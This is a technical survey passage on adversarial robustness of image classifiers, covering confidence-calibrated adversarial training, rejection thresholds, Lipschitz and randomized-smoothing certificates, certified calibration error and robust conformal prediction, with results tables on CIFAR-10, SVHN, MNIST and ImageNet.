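Adversarial training teaches a network to be highly confident in the right label everywhere within the perturbation budget, but it doesn't constrain confidence outside that budget. A slightly larger change, or one measured by another norm, can therefore produce a confident mistake. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele set an easier goal. They train the network to become less confident as an attack moves away from the natural image, hoping that confidence will stay low beyond the budget.

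Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, PGD looks for the change $\delta$ that gives some wrong class the highest confidence. The target for an attacked image is then a mixture of the true label and an even split over all $K$ classes:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda \,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)^{\rho}$$

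Here $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ gives the true label a probability of 1 and every other label 0. With ten classes and $\rho = 10$, the paper's value, the target for the true label is 1 on the clean image, 0.64 at 5% of the perturbation budget, 0.41 at 10%, and 0.101 at half the budget, which is almost an even split across the classes. The operator then rejects images whose confidence is below a threshold set to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images.

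Stutz and colleagues trained only with L-infinity attacks at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), then tested with seven attacks, most of which aimed for high confidence in a wrong class. The table compares their method with adversarial training on the same half-and-half mixture. Both use the same kind of threshold. The table gives the error rate on images that the attacker could get past the threshold, so lower is better. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

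| Attack | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, their method | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.1% |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% | 88.4% | 53.1% |
| L2 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% | 99.4% | 29.0% |
| L1 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% | 99.5% | 31.7% |
| L0 10 | 74.4% | 23.0% | 73.6% | 3.5% |

The method did much better on norms not used in its training, and it reduced clean accuracy less. Its error on clean CIFAR-10 images before any rejection was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 8.3% for an ordinary network. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector had an error of 99.0% and the Mahalanobis detector 94.1%, although none of the attacks targeted either detector's score.

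On SVHN, however, the most successful single run of any attack against the new method reached an error of 23.6%, while taking the worst result for each image over all the runs gave 39.1%. For adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Each search evidently missed many adversarial examples against the new method, so a better search might find more.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) counted an attacked image as safe if the network either labelled it correctly or rejected it. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, their method kept 43.7% of images safe from the original PGD attack but only 27.7% from their stronger set of attacks. At 16/255, the shares were 38.2% and 8.8%. The table gives the share of images that stayed safe from the stronger attacks. Training did not use the larger budget for any dataset.

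| Images and budget | Confidence-calibrated training | Adversarial training and threshold | Adversarial training and consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 83.2% | 91.6% | 96.1% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 75.5% | 0.0% | 90.4% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 45.3% | 46.1% | 55.8% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 5.5% | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 8.8% | 10.5% | 17.1% |

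Low confidence did carry over to the larger budget on MNIST, where adversarial training failed completely. On the photographs, though, plain adversarial training with a threshold did at least as well. All these tests used L-infinity budgets, so they don't measure how much of the advantage on other norms would survive a stronger attack.

The last column is Chen and colleagues' own method. It rejects an incoming image if PGD finds a very small change, about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10, that flips the label. This is the rule from the converse of Tramèr's reduction, with PGD in place of an exact search.

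Chen and colleagues also object that models trained with confidence-calibrated training reject images that have hardly changed. For 99.3% of MNIST test images, an attacker could trigger a rejection with a change of at most 0.02. The target rule makes this likely, because with a training budget of 0.3 it sets the target confidence in the right label at only 0.55 for a distance of 0.02. An attacker who wants to disable a system rather than cause wrong answers could exploit this.

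### Limiting how fast the logits can change

The results so far are only as reliable as the attacks used to test them. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical guarantee that holds for every change to the input within a stated radius, including changes that future attacks might find.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the logits can change. A network is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by some L2 distance moves the logit vector by at most $L$ times that distance. The difference between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ per unit of input distance, because the difference changes fastest when one logit falls and the other rises equally.

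Suppose the top logit's lead over the runner-up can change by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance, and a two-class network labels an image with a lead of 3, or 95.3% confidence. Within a radius of 0.5, the lead can fall by at most 1, so the confidence stays above 88%. The label cannot change within a radius of 1.5. With ten classes, the guaranteed minimum confidence is lower. If all nine other logits trail by 3 and each gap shrinks to 2, the confidence drops from 69% to 45%.

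This calculation does not use the true label, so the certificate limits how much confidence can change but does not show whether the original prediction was right. If the network is wrong about the clean image with a lead of 3, the same certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong, with at least 88% confidence, everywhere within the radius.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant $L$ of a deep network is intractable, so researchers bound each layer's constant separately and multiply the bounds. The product is often much larger than the true constant. Temperature scaling doesn't change the certified radius, because dividing the logits by $T$ divides both the top logit's lead and $L$ by $T$. Training must keep $L$ small for the certificate to be useful, but if $L$ is too small, the network can't separate the classes sharply and becomes inaccurate and underconfident.

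Lipschitz Scaling Training, which Chiron and colleagues published in July 2026, uses calibration to choose $L$. After each pass through the training data, it fits a temperature $T$ on the 10% of images held out from training and then updates the limit:

$$L \leftarrow L / T$$

If the network is overconfident, $T$ is above 1 and the limit tightens. For example, a limit of 40 and a temperature of 1.25 give a new limit of 32. Training continues until $L$ settles. A final round then adds the held-out images to the training set and keeps $L$ fixed. On CIFAR-10, $L$ settled near 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other.

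The table gives results for a ResNet-18. The offset is an optional setting in the loss that requires the right class to lead by a larger margin.

| Images | Clean accuracy | ECE, clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack, L2 0.5 | Certified accuracy, L2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 0.008 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, offset 3 | 76.9% | 0.012 | 53.0% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.3% | 0.016 | 21.3% | 10.4% |
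| Tiny-ImageNet | 42.8% | 0.021 | 21.5% | 12.9% |

The calibration is excellent, but Chiron and colleagues measured it only on clean images. Adversarial training reached about the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.9% accuracy under the same attack, but it gives no certificate.

The certified radius is also small. With $L = 34.7$, the lead can change by up to 49 per unit of distance, so a certificate at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a lead of at least 6.9. In a ten-class network, that means a confidence of at least 99.1%. The certificate covers only the label, so the lead could still shrink to almost nothing at the edge of the radius, which would lower the confidence too.

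Certificates can also serve as a detector that meets the worst-case standard, by the same converse of Tramèr's reduction. If the operator rejects every image without a certificate at 36/255, then any correctly labelled clean image that has one is safe from all attacks up to 72/255. But the network in the first row of the table labels 86.6% of clean images correctly and has certificates for only 34.5%, so this detector would reject more than half of all clean images even though the network labels them correctly.

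### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for large networks without restricting which kinds of layers they use. It makes many copies of an image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, classifies the noisy copies and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image hardly changes which noisy copies are likely, so it can't change the vote much.

The vote in randomized smoothing counts the class predicted for each noisy copy of the input but ignores the network's confidence in it. As Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, 95% of the noisy copies could vote for the same class with only 51% confidence each. With a noise level of $\sigma = 0.25$, the label would still have a certified L2 radius of 0.41.

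They therefore average the softmax values instead of the votes. If a class has an average confidence of $p$, then after any change of L2 length up to $R$ its average confidence is at least

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\Big)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, an average confidence of 90% can fall no lower than 81% at a radius of 0.1 and 61% at a radius of 0.25.

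This formula allows for the worst case, in which the network gives the class a probability of 1 on some noisy copies and 0 on the rest. Kumar and colleagues get a better limit by also using how the scores are distributed. Suppose half the noisy copies give the class 0.7 and the other half give it 0.9, for an average of 0.8. At a radius equal to $\sigma$, the formula based on the average guarantees only 0.44. Using the distribution raises the guarantee to 0.73, because every noisy copy still gives the class at least 0.7 and at least 16% of them still give it 0.9. (Both figures ignore sampling error.) In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution made the certified radii significantly larger.

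The certificate applies to the averaged classifier, not to the original network. It uses a finite sample of noisy copies, so it has a small chance of being wrong, which the operator sets in advance. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a failure probability of 0.001.

### Certifying calibration

A limit on each image's confidence doesn't directly limit calibration error, which depends on many images together. Emde and colleagues first showed how much an attacker can raise this error without changing any labels. On ImageNet, changes of at most 2/255 per pixel raised the calibration error of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 0.037 to 0.472. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the worst of their attacks raised it from 0.090 to 0.135.

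They then used smoothing to find a lower and an upper limit on the confidence of each prediction under perturbations within a given radius. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It is worst when the attacker lowers the confidence of every right answer to its lower limit and raises that of every wrong answer to its upper limit.

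Lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones does not always maximize ECE, because underconfidence and overconfidence within a bin cancel. Suppose a bin contains one right and one wrong answer, and each confidence can lie anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. Moving the right answer to 0.6 and the wrong one to 0.8 gives an average confidence of 0.7, which is 0.2 above the accuracy of 0.5. Moving both to 0.8 gives a gap of 0.3. Finding the worst case requires choosing a confidence and a bin for every image, which Emde and colleagues do with an approximate solver.

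The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for the most accurate networks at each radius. *Calibration training* is extra adversarial training on images altered to damage calibration, and the last column gives results for the better of two versions.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case calibration error, adversarial training | With calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 |
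| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.471 |

At a radius of 0.5, the guarantee allows confidence and accuracy to differ by 40 to 50 percentage points, which is too much for the confidence to be useful. The figures also cover only images whose label is certified at that radius. They are estimates of the bound because the solver may miss the true worst case, whereas the Brier score figures are strict guarantees. Calibration training helped on smaller datasets, but the improvement on ImageNet was only 1% to 2%.

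Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, offer a cheaper method that works on an existing network with no smoothing or retraining. For each confidence bin $k$, they bound the gap between accuracy and average confidence after any change of L2 length up to $R$ by

$$\big|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\big| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2 m_k}} + L_k R$$

The first term is the gap on clean images. The second term allows for sampling error with $m_k$ images in the bin and $\alpha = 0.05$, and the third allows for changes in confidence. With a clean gap of 0.05, 100 images, $L_k = 0.5$ and $R = 0.1$, the bound is 0.05 + 0.136 + 0.05, or about 0.24. The bound applies only to images whose confidence is far enough from the edges of the bin to stay inside it.

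Fillioux and colleagues tested the method on 11 medical image tasks at a radius of 0.1, with four attacks and random noise. On the eight tasks where test images resembled the training images, the bound held for 90% to 99% of bins. Two simpler bounds, based on measured calibration error on altered images, held for fewer than half. But the method's bound was loose, differing from the measured gap by an average of 0.44 to 0.59 for a ResNet-18, when the largest possible gap is 1. On the other three tasks, where test images were less similar to the training images, it held for only 23% to 57% of bins with the same network.

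A true certificate would not fail this often under attacks within its radius. The weak point is $L_k$, the largest gradient of the confidence at the images themselves, because confidence may change faster a short distance away. The sampling term also doesn't account for labels that an attack flips. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step, and its bounds are better read as estimates than as guarantees.

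### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction, the source of the credibility score in deep k-nearest neighbours, can guarantee how often its output includes the true label. It returns every label whose score passes a threshold, rather than one label with a confidence. The operator sets the threshold on held-out images so that the returned set contains the true label for, say, 90% of clean images. An attack can break this guarantee by pushing the true label's score below the threshold.

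Robust conformal prediction lowers the threshold by the most that an attack within the budget could lower the true label's score. Emde and colleagues cite two versions for certified networks, by Hechtlinger and colleagues (2019) and Gendler and colleagues (2022). Smoothing limits how far an attack can lower the score. For example, if the averaged confidence in the true label is at least 0.30 for 90% of clean images and $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothing formula gives the threshold for each budget. Suppose a network gives an image average scores of 0.70 for "truck", 0.17 for "car", 0.08 for "ship", 0.02 for "aeroplane" and 0.005 for each of six animals.

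| L2 budget | Threshold | Labels returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | truck |
| 0.125 | 0.153 | truck, car |
| 0.25 | 0.064 | truck, car, ship |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | truck, car, ship, aeroplane |
| 0.6 | 0.002 | all ten |

At each budget, the set contains the true label for at least about 90% of images, whatever the attacker does within it. The guarantee becomes less informative as the budget grows because the sets get larger, and a set of all ten labels gives the operator no information. Clean images get larger sets too, because the operator can't know which images someone has altered.

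The 90% is an average over images, so the guarantee doesn't show which sets are wrong. If the network makes confident mistakes on 5% of clean images, it can return a set containing only a wrong label for each of those images and still satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also requires the unaltered images to come from the same source as the held-out ones, and the attacker to stay within the budget the operator assumed.
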